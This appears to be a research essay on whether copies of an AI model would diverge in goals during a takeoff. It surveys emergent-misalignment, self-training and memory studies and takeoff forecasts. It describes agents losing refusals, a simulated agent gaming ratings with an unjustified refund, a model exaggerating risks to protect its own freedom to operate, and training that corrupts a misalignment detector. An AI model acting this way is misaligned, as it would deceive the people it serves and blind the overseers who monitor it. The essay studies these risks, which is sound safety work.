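Two findings in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggest that copies with a common snapshot and the same fine-tuning would change in similar ways, so most of their change would belong to the shared term $s(t)$. The researchers tried different learning schedules, which control how strongly each stage of training changes the weights, and found no strong run that learned the narrow material equally well and stayed better behaved in general. They could also partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand.

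Small differences in the training examples can matter more. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed different selections of 20% of the harmful examples from a fine-tuning set. Removing one selection lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points, and removing another raised it by 10. Two copies trained on those reduced sets would differ by 15 points even though they shared at least 60% of the original harmful examples. But the removed examples were chosen for their estimated influence on the model, so copies with randomly different examples would probably differ by less.

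The most direct evidence about different jobs comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which compares models fine-tuned from the same base on different kinds of data. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that goes with misaligned answers, and compare two such directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$\cos(u,v) = \dfrac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$,

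which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Earlier work had found values mostly above 0.8 and concluded that misaligned models converge on one internal pattern. The new comparison confirmed high similarity among models trained on requests for advice or general conversation. Between these and models trained on data in the form of code, the similarity was low and sometimes negative.

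Removing a model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model with the same base made it more misaligned. So two descendants of one model can behave badly through different internal patterns. This weakens Hubinger's expectation that similar starting points lead to similar failures, at least when the copies learn from different material, though such models might still pursue the same end.

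All these figures deserve some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it much more fragile than earlier reports suggested, and sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had appeared to reverse the damage almost at once. This fragility makes it hard to predict how much drift a given amount of training will cause. If such minor features can decide whether a model changes at all, copies with similar jobs might drift differently by chance.

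### Learning from their own work

The large public chatbots have done little learning in their weights after release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) explains that conversations with users don't change the weights of a deployed model; developers train and test a new version separately, then release it. Frequent updates from real use, like Cursor's, are still unusual. Evidence on longer periods of learning therefore comes mostly from laboratory agents that train themselves or build up a memory.

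In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let versions of Qwen2.5-7B train themselves for 200 steps by setting themselves coding problems and learning from trying to solve them. Every ten steps, the researchers tested how safely the models responded to a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell as training went on, even though the self-made training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

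A second kind of self-training also weakened the caution of an agent that operates a computer. Before training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal information, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, which matters here because a model can lose the habit of refusing without gaining a new goal.

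Memory changed behaviour in fewer rounds. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of real software problems, and the agent summarised useful strategies after each round. Before this work, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter were neither refusals nor successes. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

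They also tested whether memories of past success could lead an agent to cheat the people it worked for. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, they gave seven leading models a history of actions and their ratings. On average, the models responded unsafely in 71.8% of cases, for example by repeating what had earned high ratings when it no longer served the customer. Without the memories, no model responded unsafely. The researchers wrote most of these histories themselves, so the result shows how models respond to misleading experience, but not how often they would encounter it in real work.

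In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up experience naturally over 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. It remained safe until the test at round 60, when its behaviour suddenly collapsed. Its records showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had approved an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This was one simulated history with few test questions, but if single events can have such an effect, copies with the same job and weights could diverge simply because different customers contacted them.

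*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* measures the effect of biased memories, such as a record that a user was impatient. Across 105 scenarios, eight models chose worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers wrote these memories too, and they measured an agent's choices at one moment rather than over months of work.

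Some pressures would make copies drift in mostly the same way, because nearly every copy would face them. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from its users and refuses some requests from security professionals. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when people object.

### Comparing copies with one another

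A few experiments compare systems that started from the same model, mostly on personality, beliefs or everyday behaviour. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid. All used the same language model and began without a personality or memories. They could move and exchange messages with agents up to five squares away, and each kept its own written memory. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) says that the agents came to differ in behaviour, emotion and personality, and notes that studies of this kind observe the differences without isolating their causes.

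Separate training can also produce such differences. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) gave versions of a model further pretraining on different subjects, then gave each a multiple-choice test of personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The versions had measurably different profiles. A copy trained on law might therefore answer questions about itself differently from one trained on medicine, but the two could still pursue the same goal.

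Copies of a model can disagree somewhat even without any lasting change. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) had one model reason about the same case several times and then estimate a probability. Answers that followed the same line of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different ones. But reasoning from one attempt still helped predict the answers in another, which suggests instances with the same weights tend to hold similar beliefs.

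Repeated runs in the trading experiments also show how much copies of a model differ, although the researchers mostly report averages. When Menon and colleagues had models continue a transcript from GPT-4o mini, most models varied considerably from run to run. Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of their hardest test. In a large majority of its runs, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that differed from the assigned one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Copies of some models can therefore come to disagree about their instructions within one session, while copies of other models still agree under the same conditions.

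The most extensive comparison is by Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They created a society of 50 agents that used the same model but had different written personas. The agents had no assigned task and spent their time posting, sending messages and joining group chats. The researchers ran this society ten times from identical starting conditions and saved each agent's state at eleven points over 65 hours. Each persona therefore had ten copies that started out identical and then accumulated separate histories.

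The ten runs had a common start and then separate histories, but 32 of the 37 measures that described the society as a whole were stable across them. The same pairs of agents also tended to form lasting contacts in different runs. Even after accounting for how sociable each agent was, 2.7 times as many pairs recurred in at least five runs as chance would predict. But this tendency appeared only with the main model and set of personas, and it isn't direct evidence about goals.

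Alisch and colleagues also swapped memories between agents with different characters. One agent had a strongly authoritarian persona and scored far outside the normal range on the study's personality tests. When 20 other agents received its accumulated memories but kept their own personas, their scores moved on average about 60% of the way towards its scores. Their scores moved slightly less when they received the authoritarian persona but kept their own memories. When an agent restarted inside a running society with another agent's memory and conversation history, it behaved like that other agent from its next turn.

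These results suggest that lasting notes could carry large differences between copies with the same weights. They don't show how quickly such differences would arise, because the authoritarian agent had its unusual character from the start and wrote its memories accordingly. Two copies that both began as ordinary assistants would first have to develop different characters. All the recipients also took their memories from the same extreme donor, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how notes from a copy doing contract law would affect a copy doing chemistry.

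Some researchers prevent this kind of change. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes 13 agents that used a social network for AI systems. The researchers didn't let any agent edit the file that described its character, to avoid personality drift. That makes sense in a study of what different personas do, but it removes one way copies could diverge.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose tests that could measure divergence more directly. They expect instances of one system to follow different paths as they encounter different users and tasks, but give no measurements of their own. In their proposed sandboxes, a system would go through long series of real or simulated interactions in parallel. Evaluators would pause its learning at regular intervals, test what it can do and tends to do,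 and use the results to predict how its behaviour might change after release.

With several copies from one snapshot, the same tests would show how far they had moved apart. If $b_i(t)$ is the profile of copy $i$ at time $t$, the average difference among $n$ copies is

$D(t) = \dfrac{2}{n(n-1)} \displaystyle\sum_{i<j} \lVert b_i(t) - b_j(t) \rVert$.

Shared changes cancel out here too, and evaluators would subtract the ordinary variation between repeated tests of one copy. To learn about goals, they would also have to include situations in which copies with different aims would choose differently, because a profile of coding ability and politeness could leave out the differences that matter in a takeover.

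The table lists the measured changes and how much learning or use each one took. None of these amounts is given in days of ordinary work.

| Study | Amount of learning or use | Measured change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | 30 trading steps under pressure | Drift scores of 0.25–0.93 with a plain prompt; almost none with an emphatic one | Same model without pressure |
| Arike and colleagues | 16–64 steps with a temporary goal; the longest over 90,000 tokens | Substantial for GPT-4o mini at 16 steps; minimal for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64 | Same model without the temporary goal |
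| Menon and colleagues | 30 steps under pressure | Zero in newer models, apart from minor fluctuations | Assigned goal |
| Menon and colleagues | 10 steps after a 30-step transcript from a weaker agent | Many models took on drift; GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered | Assigned goal |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | 8 fine-tuning steps in an artificial world | Undesired behaviour in 15–18% of answers in other domains, for an easy task | Rate in the trained domain |
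| *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* | Fine-tuning without 20% of the harmful examples | Misalignment rate 5 points lower or 10 points higher, depending on the examples | Model trained on the full set |
| Shao and colleagues | 200 steps of self-training | Gradual decline in safe responses | Earlier versions of the same model |
| Shao and colleagues | 3 rounds of work stored in memory | Refusals down from 99.4% to 54.4% | Same agent without the memory |
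| Shao and colleagues | 100 rounds of simulated customer service | Sudden loss of safety at the round-60 test | Same agent in earlier rounds |
| Alisch and colleagues | Memories built up over as much as 65 hours | Recipients moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's personality results | Other agents using the same model |

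## Does divergence grow steadily, level off or come in jumps?

The experiments described so far measure how much a system has changed after some amount of learning, such as three rounds of work or 200 steps of self-training. Estimating a divergence time from such a measurement requires an assumption about how changes add up. Dividing the change by the time it took and multiplying by a longer time works only if divergence grows at a constant rate.

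*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of curve can matter. The researchers recorded a small model's weights during its first 75 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, a kind of training that strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They then fitted a straight line and a polynomial curve to those 75 steps and used each to predict the weights at later steps. With the weights predicted for step 100, the model solved 67.8% of test problems using the straight line and 66.9% using the polynomial. With the weights predicted for step 300, it solved 70.1% using the straight line and 0.2% using the polynomial.

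### Four patterns of growth

Treat a copy's goals as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, where each dimension stands for how much the copy cares about one thing. Two copies start at the same point, and the distance $D$ between them is their divergence. Like the earlier notation, this is a simplification, but it is enough to compare patterns of growth. Suppose evaluators find a typical distance of 1 after one month, and suppose copies can no longer act together once they are 6 apart. (Both numbers are invented, and "typical" means the square root of the average squared distance.)

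**Random steps.** Each update moves each copy a random amount, with a standard deviation of $s$ in every dimension and no preferred direction. The variances of independent steps add up, so after $n$ updates the two copies differ by a variance of $2ns^2$ in each dimension, and over all dimensions

$E[D^2] = 2nds^2$.

The typical distance grows with the square root of $n$ because many of the steps cancel out. With 100 dimensions, one update a day and $s = 0.0129$, the distance is 1 after 30 updates. Reaching 6 takes 36 times as many updates, or about three years.

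**A pull back to a shared centre.** The copies still drift at random with strength $s$, but something also draws each of them back towards a common point, and it pulls harder the further away they are. Giving every copy the same daily training in good character might have this effect. If the pull has strength $k$, then

$E[D^2] = \dfrac{ds^2}{k}\left(1 - e^{-2kt}\right)$.

At first this is almost the same as $2ds^2t$, the formula for random steps in continuous time. Later the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the squared distance levels off at $ds^2/k$. With $k = 0.25$ per month, the pull towards the centre would on its own remove 22% of a copy's distance from it each month. If the distance between two copies is 1 after the first month, it levels off at about 1.6, and a typical pair never gets near 6. If the centre itself moved, that would only add shared drift.

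**Different jobs.** Each job pushes its copies steadily in one direction, so the distance grows in proportion to time:

$D = \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert\, t$,

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the speeds and directions of the two copies. At 1 per month, the copies are 6 apart after six months. If both move at speed $v$ and their directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, this becomes $D = vt\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. Copies with unrelated directions ($c = 0$) separate at 1.41 times their own speed, and copies with $c = 0.8$ at 0.63 times. Even quite similar training would only roughly halve the rate.

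A pull towards a shared centre would also limit this kind of divergence, to $\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert / k$, but the limit may be too high to help. If the copies are again 1 apart after the first month, a pull of 0.25 per month limits the distance between them to about 4.5. A pull of 0.1 per month raises the limit to 10.5, and the distance passes 6 after eight and a half months.

**Rare sudden changes.** A copy stays exactly as it was until some event gives it a different goal. If such events happen at rate $r$ per copy, the chance that a copy has changed by time $t$ is

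$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$.

Suppose each copy has a 0.5% chance of changing each month, and each change moves it a distance of 10 in a direction of its own. The typical distance between two copies after one month is the same, 1, although in about 99% of pairs neither copy has changed. After a year, 5.8% of copies have changed, and 11% of pairs include at least one that has.

| Pattern | 1 month | 2 months | 12 months | 36 months | When copies are 6 apart |
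|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 | After 3 years |
| Random steps with a pull | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Never, for a typical pair |
| Different jobs | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | After 6 months |
| Rare sudden changes | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11% of pairs within 1 year, 30% within 3 |

The same measurement at one month is therefore compatible with copies diverging after six months, after three years or never. The rows for random steps and sudden changes are nearly identical for all three years, but the groups they describe are very different. After a year, random steps leave almost every pair about 3.5 apart and still able to cooperate, while sudden changes leave most copies identical and a few far beyond the limit. Whether those few could spoil a joint plan depends on the group's tolerance.

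Real training doesn't always follow the square-root rule, even when it looks random. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five image-recognition networks whose performance had stopped improving. The weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their squared distance from the starting point grew as $n^c$, where $n$ is the number of training steps and $c = 1$ would be an ordinary random walk. For linear regression, a much simpler problem, they derived a process that settles around a fixed point, like a random walk with a pull toward that point.

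Growth can also be far slower. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) applies a general rule, $D \sim t^{1/w}$, to the weights of networks in training. When $w$ is above 2, growth is slower than the square root of time. With $w = 4$, the imaginary copies would need 1,296 months, or 108 years, to get 6 apart. Growth is slower still in the theory in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), because the weights have to cross higher and higher barriers to get further away. Distance therefore grows only as a power of the logarithm of time.

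### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal hypothesize that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes, even if developers select for alignment throughout, as long as they rely on fixed and imperfect tests. They call this the Alignment Drift Hypothesis.

They illustrate it with an imaginary system, Agent-0, that needs a long-term memory to do months of research. The memory also changes what the agents want, sometimes because they have thought about moral philosophy and sometimes for no reason they can identify. Developers use lie detectors to find the agents that have changed, and adjust the training until the detectors no longer flag any. But the memories keep growing and the agents drift again. Since developers correct only the changes they can detect, hidden misalignment becomes more common with every round.

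The argument for the hypothesis uses an analogy from thermodynamics. Heat concentrated in a pot tends to spread through a cold room because there are far more ways for it to be spread out. Alignment is likewise a very specific arrangement, so random changes should tend to lead away from it. Selecting against misalignment could counter this, as a burner keeps the pot hot, but it might stop working, as a burner does when it runs out of fuel. A language model trained for too long against one fixed scoring system learns to give answers that score well without being good. Similarly, AI copies might drift into forms of misalignment that a fixed set of alignment tests doesn't detect.

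Clymer and colleagues raise a good objection to this themselves. Misalignment that stays hidden from every detector is also a very specific arrangement, so it isn't clear why drift would lead there. One possible answer is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but as far as they know, nobody has tested this. If it's true, copies that drifted independently into such a large set of goals would probably end up with different ones, so the argument that drift leads to misalignment also implies that the misaligned copies would disagree with each other. A commenter on the essay expects instead that, at least in today's models, damage to the fine-tuning would mostly return a model to the behaviour of the original pretrained model. In that case, all the copies would drift towards the same behaviour.

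To see how fast drift might go, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents. All began aligned, but each had its own randomly chosen probability of drifting and its own degree of detectability. As the simulation removed drifters that it detected, the agents most prone to drift disappeared, and the survivors' expected time until misalignment rose in proportion to the number of steps. If that time is $an$ after $n$ steps, each step costs about $1/(an)$ of the aligned agents, and the loss between steps $n_1$ and $n_2$ is roughly

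$\dfrac{1}{a}\ln\dfrac{n_2}{n_1}$

while most agents are still aligned. Alignment therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it falls by 5 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it falls by about 5 more between steps 100 and 1,000. Someone who extended the early rate in a straight line would have expected a further loss of 50 points.

This result depends on the starting population. In the first simulation, many agents had a drift probability close to zero, so there were many stable agents to select. When Clymer and colleagues changed the distribution, the expected time until misalignment still rose linearly but more slowly, and more misalignment became undetectable before drift slowed. They conclude that drift could be too slow to matter or very quick.

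Selection slows drift only if some agents are more stable than others. Copies of one model may therefore be an unfavourable case for the developers, because 100,000 copies with the same weights and memory start with the same tendency to drift. If the company replaced each detected drifter with a fresh copy of the snapshot, the replacement would be just as likely to drift. Differences in stability could still arise from the copies' jobs. Suppose half the copies have jobs that cause a sudden change at a rate of 10% per month and the other half have jobs with a rate of 0.1%. About 5% of all copies would change in the first month. Applying that average rate to every copy would give a forecast of 95% changed after five years, but the true figure would be 53%, because nearly all the copies with risky jobs would have changed and few of the others would have.

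The second toy model replaces the population with one system that learns by small adjustments, as neural networks do. It has only four parameters, including a bias in its misalignment detector. If the system is 80% aligned and the bias is 10%, the detector reports 90%. Random nudges sometimes push the system towards misalignment. When the detector registers this, training can reduce the reported problem by making the system more aligned or by making the detector less accurate, and it does a little of each. Over many corrections, the detector's bias grows so large that alignment can fall to zero without any penalty.

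But spoiling a detector might also damage abilities the system needs, for example if the detector relies on concepts that the system uses to write code. Clymer and colleagues represented this in their model by adding a penalty for detector bias, and the system stayed aligned when the penalty was high enough. The model can therefore produce either a collapse or a stable level, depending on the size of the penalty, which nobody has measured in a real system.

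Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test the claim that AI systems drift into misalignment when nothing selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models and gave them emails that posed a choice between following the law and protecting themselves. In one, the model had to help a campaign against mandatory off-switches for AI, either with an accurate technical assessment or with exaggerated warnings that would protect its own freedom to operate. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the claim either. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

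They guess that their hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or not a problem in practice, though they consider it a real possibility for more capable systems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, so it should have been likely to drift, yet its written reasoning seems mostly harmless. Most of the misalignment they have seen looks like a character from the pretraining text or a habit that training rewarded, which isn't what random drift would produce. They also think developers might improve their tests faster than drift makes them ineffective.

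### Which pattern do the measurements resemble?

The answer seems to differ between kinds of learning. For long conversations, the evidence favours levelling off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked models to rewrite a passage in an academic style while a user kept requesting a chattier one. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next as

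$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$.

When $b$ is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, which suggests that something pulls the gap back towards a stable level, and the gap should settle at $-a/b$. For one Llama model this level was 20.4, and it was 17.6 when the researchers repeated the original instructions along the way.

The fit is weaker evidence for a pull than it looks. If the gap varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the turn before, $b$ would come out at about −1, and several of the fitted values are close to that. Another is −2.4, which would imply ever larger swings, but chance could easily produce that value with only eight turns. Dongre and colleagues also compared different models, which disagreed from the first turn, and they distinguish losing track of the conversation from a change in values.

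Change from fine-tuning slows down but doesn't clearly stop. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models became at predicting general text after fine-tuning on one subject. This forgetting grew as a power of the amount of fine-tuning text, with an exponent of 0.10 for Wikipedia articles and 0.45 for medical abstracts. Ten times as much text multiplied it by about 1.3 for Wikipedia and 2.8 for the abstracts. Forgetting isn't distance between goals, so these exponents don't show which of the four patterns divergence follows, but they are a reason not to assume that it continues at its early rate.

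Making 1% of the training text general prevented most of this forgetting. Copies that all received the same general text might therefore stay closer together. In the fitted formula, the general text divides the forgetting by a constant (about 4 for scientific papers) but leaves the exponent unchanged, which would slow divergence without limiting how far it could eventually go.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a similar slowing curve over 260 updates, and also happened to compare two versions fine-tuned from the same model. The original Llama 2 chat model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. A version trained on news articles refused 24, and a version trained to follow instructions refused 16. Neither refused anything that the original had accepted. Both versions had drifted towards fewer refusals, but they disagreed with each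 other on at least 8 of the 50 requests.

Models change in the closest to a straight line when they are trained with reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested 13 combinations of models, data and methods, and tracked each weight and the probabilities of particular words. In every combination, a straight line explained more than 70% of the typical variation over time, compared with about 40% for the weights in ordinary fine-tuning on examples. They attribute this to noise in the rewards, which makes each update erratic but cancels out over many updates, leaving a steady push towards whatever succeeds most often.

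Steady divergence would separate copies with different jobs fastest, except where their jobs reward the same habits. But weights can move in a straight line without behaviour changing steadily. In Wei and colleagues' calculations, the weights moved as far between steps 400 and 500 as in any other 100 steps, yet accuracy rose only from 70.9% to 71.6%.

The clearest candidate for a sudden change is the simulated customer-service agent whose behaviour collapsed after one well-rated refund. Earlier work had also reported an abrupt transition in emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for it again and found no consistent link between abrupt turns in the weights and misaligned behaviour. Some apparent jumps may come from the scoring. The paper counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score fell below 30 out of 100, so a steady slide from 60 to 20 would show no change until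 the score passed 30, and would then look like a jump.

The parallel tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could distinguish the patterns, given enough copies and scores sensitive enough to detect small changes. Each time the period doubles, the distance should grow by a factor of 1.4 for random steps, double for a steady push, and hardly change once it has levelled off. In the table, random steps with and without a pull differ by only about a tenth after two months, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but by a factor of two after a year. Comparing copies that share a job with copies that don't would show how much of the divergence comes from the work.

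Rare changes are the hardest to rule out. If each copy had a 0.5% chance of changing each month, evaluators would have to watch 100 copies for six months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. If they watched ten copies for a month, they would have a 95% chance of seeing none.

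## How much separate learning would copies do during a takeoff?

The amount of separate learning depends on how long the takeoff lasts, how much each copy would experience in that time, and how much of that experience it would not share with other copies.

### How long might takeoff last?

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario featuring Agent-3. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) simulates progress through a series of milestones. An automated coder (AC) can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Counting from AC to ASI starts somewhat before takeoff proper, because an AI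 that can do all the coding may still be worse than people at other work.

Eli Lifland adjusted the model's results towards a faster takeoff, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He later gave a median estimate and a long tail in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The interview was released in August, but its figures predate his April update. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* uses different endpoints and gives a slightly longer time between them.

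| Forecast | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters, December 2025 | AC to ASI | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
| Lifland's adjusted view, December 2025 | AC to ASI | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Lifland on AXRP | AC to ASI | Median 2 years, 80th percentile about 10 years |
| Lifland on AXRP | AC to TED-AI | Median about 1.25 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, to AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |

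Daniel Kokotajlo also thinks takeoff will be faster than the model predicts. His published medians for AC and TED-AI are about a year apart. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave his TED-AI median as December 2030, when his AC median was late 2029. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his AC median to mid-2028 and made his TED-AI median earlier by a similar amount. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog quotes his August TED-AI median as November 2028.

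However, the gap between two medians can be a poor guide to the length of takeoff. Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, yet he expected the step between them to take about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because the distributions have long tails. Suppose AC is equally likely to arrive in 2, 4 or 12 years, and TED-AI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 6 years later. The median is 4 years for AC and 8 years for TED-AI, a gap of 4 years, although the median step is only 2 years.

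*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the latest update, gives very short takeoffs a lower probability than before. It adds the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead also set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. He capped the length of takeoff in many others, because automated chip production would speed up slow takeoffs. All these forecasts now assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make takeoff longer than they predict.

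### Does each improvement speed up the next?

Much of the range comes from uncertainty about feedback. In the simplified version that Lifland describes to AXRP, research accumulates into a stock $R$, which determines how efficiently software uses computing power. Raising that efficiency $E$ tenfold takes $10^{\beta}$ times as much accumulated research. In return, a tenfold gain in efficiency improves the AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, so that research goes $10^M$ times as fast. Together,

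$E \propto R^{1/\beta}, \qquad \dfrac{dR}{dt} \propto E^M = R^{M/\beta}$.

Each doubling of research speed therefore takes $b = 2^{\beta/M - 1}$ times as long as the one before. If $M$ is greater than $\beta$, $b$ is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the last.

In the median case of the December model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. But the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took less than 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take under ten months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last ($b = 0.7$), and six and a half years when each takes 1.2 times as long ($b = 1.2$). Growth in computing power and better coding would shorten both times.

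Kokotajlo and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier model by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which relies mainly on trends in how much computing power AI needs to reach the same performance. It considers software improvements without growth in the supply of computing power. The difference in method matters because nobody has good public measurements of how quickly AI's research taste improves, and Kokotajlo trusts his own model less on takeoff than on when AC will arrive.

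A long, gradual acceleration is also possible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that some research tasks will always need people and will hold back the rest. If AI automates a fraction $f$ of the tasks, human labour goes $1/(1-f)$ times as far, which is twice as far at 50% and 100 times as far at 99%. Kwa assumes that $f$ was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and his median for 99% is 2032. He is forecasting when automation arrives, not takeoff, but on his timeline copies could diverge over six years of doing a growing share of AI research before people become nearly unnecessary. Most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035.

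### Years of experience in a month

A fast copy can experience a great deal in a short takeoff. The earlier *AI 2027* forecast defined a superhuman coder partly by speed. It had to match a company with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast. A copy working at 30 times human speed gets 2.5 years of experience in a month and 30 years in a one-year takeoff. If it also thinks 30 times as fast as a person and runs day and night, one month gives it as many working hours as a person gets in about ten years of 40-hour weeks.

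It is less certain how much of this experience would change the copy's goals. A copy that runs experiments may spend most of its time waiting for results, because AI companies have a limited supply of computing power. Rewards from its work would then arrive much less than 30 times as fast. The copy doesn't have to wait for results in the same way to reflect, so it might work through doubts about its values at full speed while its experiments run. Drift from job rewards and drift from reflection could therefore speed up by very different factors.

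Current AI systems also need much more data than people to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and continual learning the two most plausible limitations of today's methods. He isn't sure AI needs to overcome either before it can greatly accelerate research, and he expects such breakthroughs soon after the acceleration begins. If that's right, copies might learn little on the job early in a takeoff and start to diverge only in the later months, after their own research has made continual learning practical. The copies would also be working fastest in those months.

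### Would a faster takeoff leave less time to drift?

If drift depends on calendar time, a takeoff of six months gives copies less chance to diverge than one of six years. But if drift depends on learning, and takeoff requires a certain amount of learning, then faster learning makes both drift and takeoff happen sooner.

In the original *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, help from AI shortens the calendar time between milestones without reducing the amount of research needed. The forecasters first estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without the new AI, then divided by the speed-up it would provide. In Lifland's example, three years of human research takes about seven months at five times the speed.

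Suppose a takeoff requires $W$ human-years of work in total, and $N$ copies share it equally, each working at $v$ times human speed. The calendar time $T$ and the experience $x$ of each copy are

$T = \dfrac{W}{Nv}, \qquad x = vT = \dfrac{W}{N}$.

The speed $v$ has no effect on $x$. If takeoff requires a million human-years of work and 100,000 copies do it at 30 times human speed, takeoff lasts four months and each copy gets ten years of experience. Doubling the speed cuts takeoff to two months, but each copy still gets ten years. Doubling the number of copies instead also cuts takeoff to two months, but each copy gets only five years.

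How much each copy learns separately therefore depends more on what makes a takeoff fast than on how long it lasts. Extra copies spread the work, so each one learns less, though real research divides less neatly than the formula assumes because some steps can't start until others finish. Better research taste reduces $W$ itself, because the copies need fewer experiments for the same progress. In the AI Futures Model, the fastest takeoffs usually come from better taste, so they might leave copies more alike than equally short takeoffs that come from raw speed.

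The kind of work copies do also affects how far their goals diverge. In a takeoff driven by software research, most of the important copies have similar jobs at one company and similar rewards, which would push many of their goals in the same direction. Lifland thinks the slower takeoffs will be shorter than the model predicts, partly because hardware and the whole economy would be automated. Copies in such a takeoff would design chips, run factories and sell insurance, so they would have more varied reasons to diverge, as well as more time.

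Faster work also leaves less time for anything meant to keep the copies together. In the invented example comparing patterns of divergence, copies were 1 unit apart after a month and could no longer act together once they were 6 units apart. Suppose that month was at human speed, and that copies working 30 times as fast also drift 30 times as fast. Copies pushed steadily apart by different jobs would then be 6 units apart after six days instead of six months. Copies changing at random would take about five weeks instead of three years.

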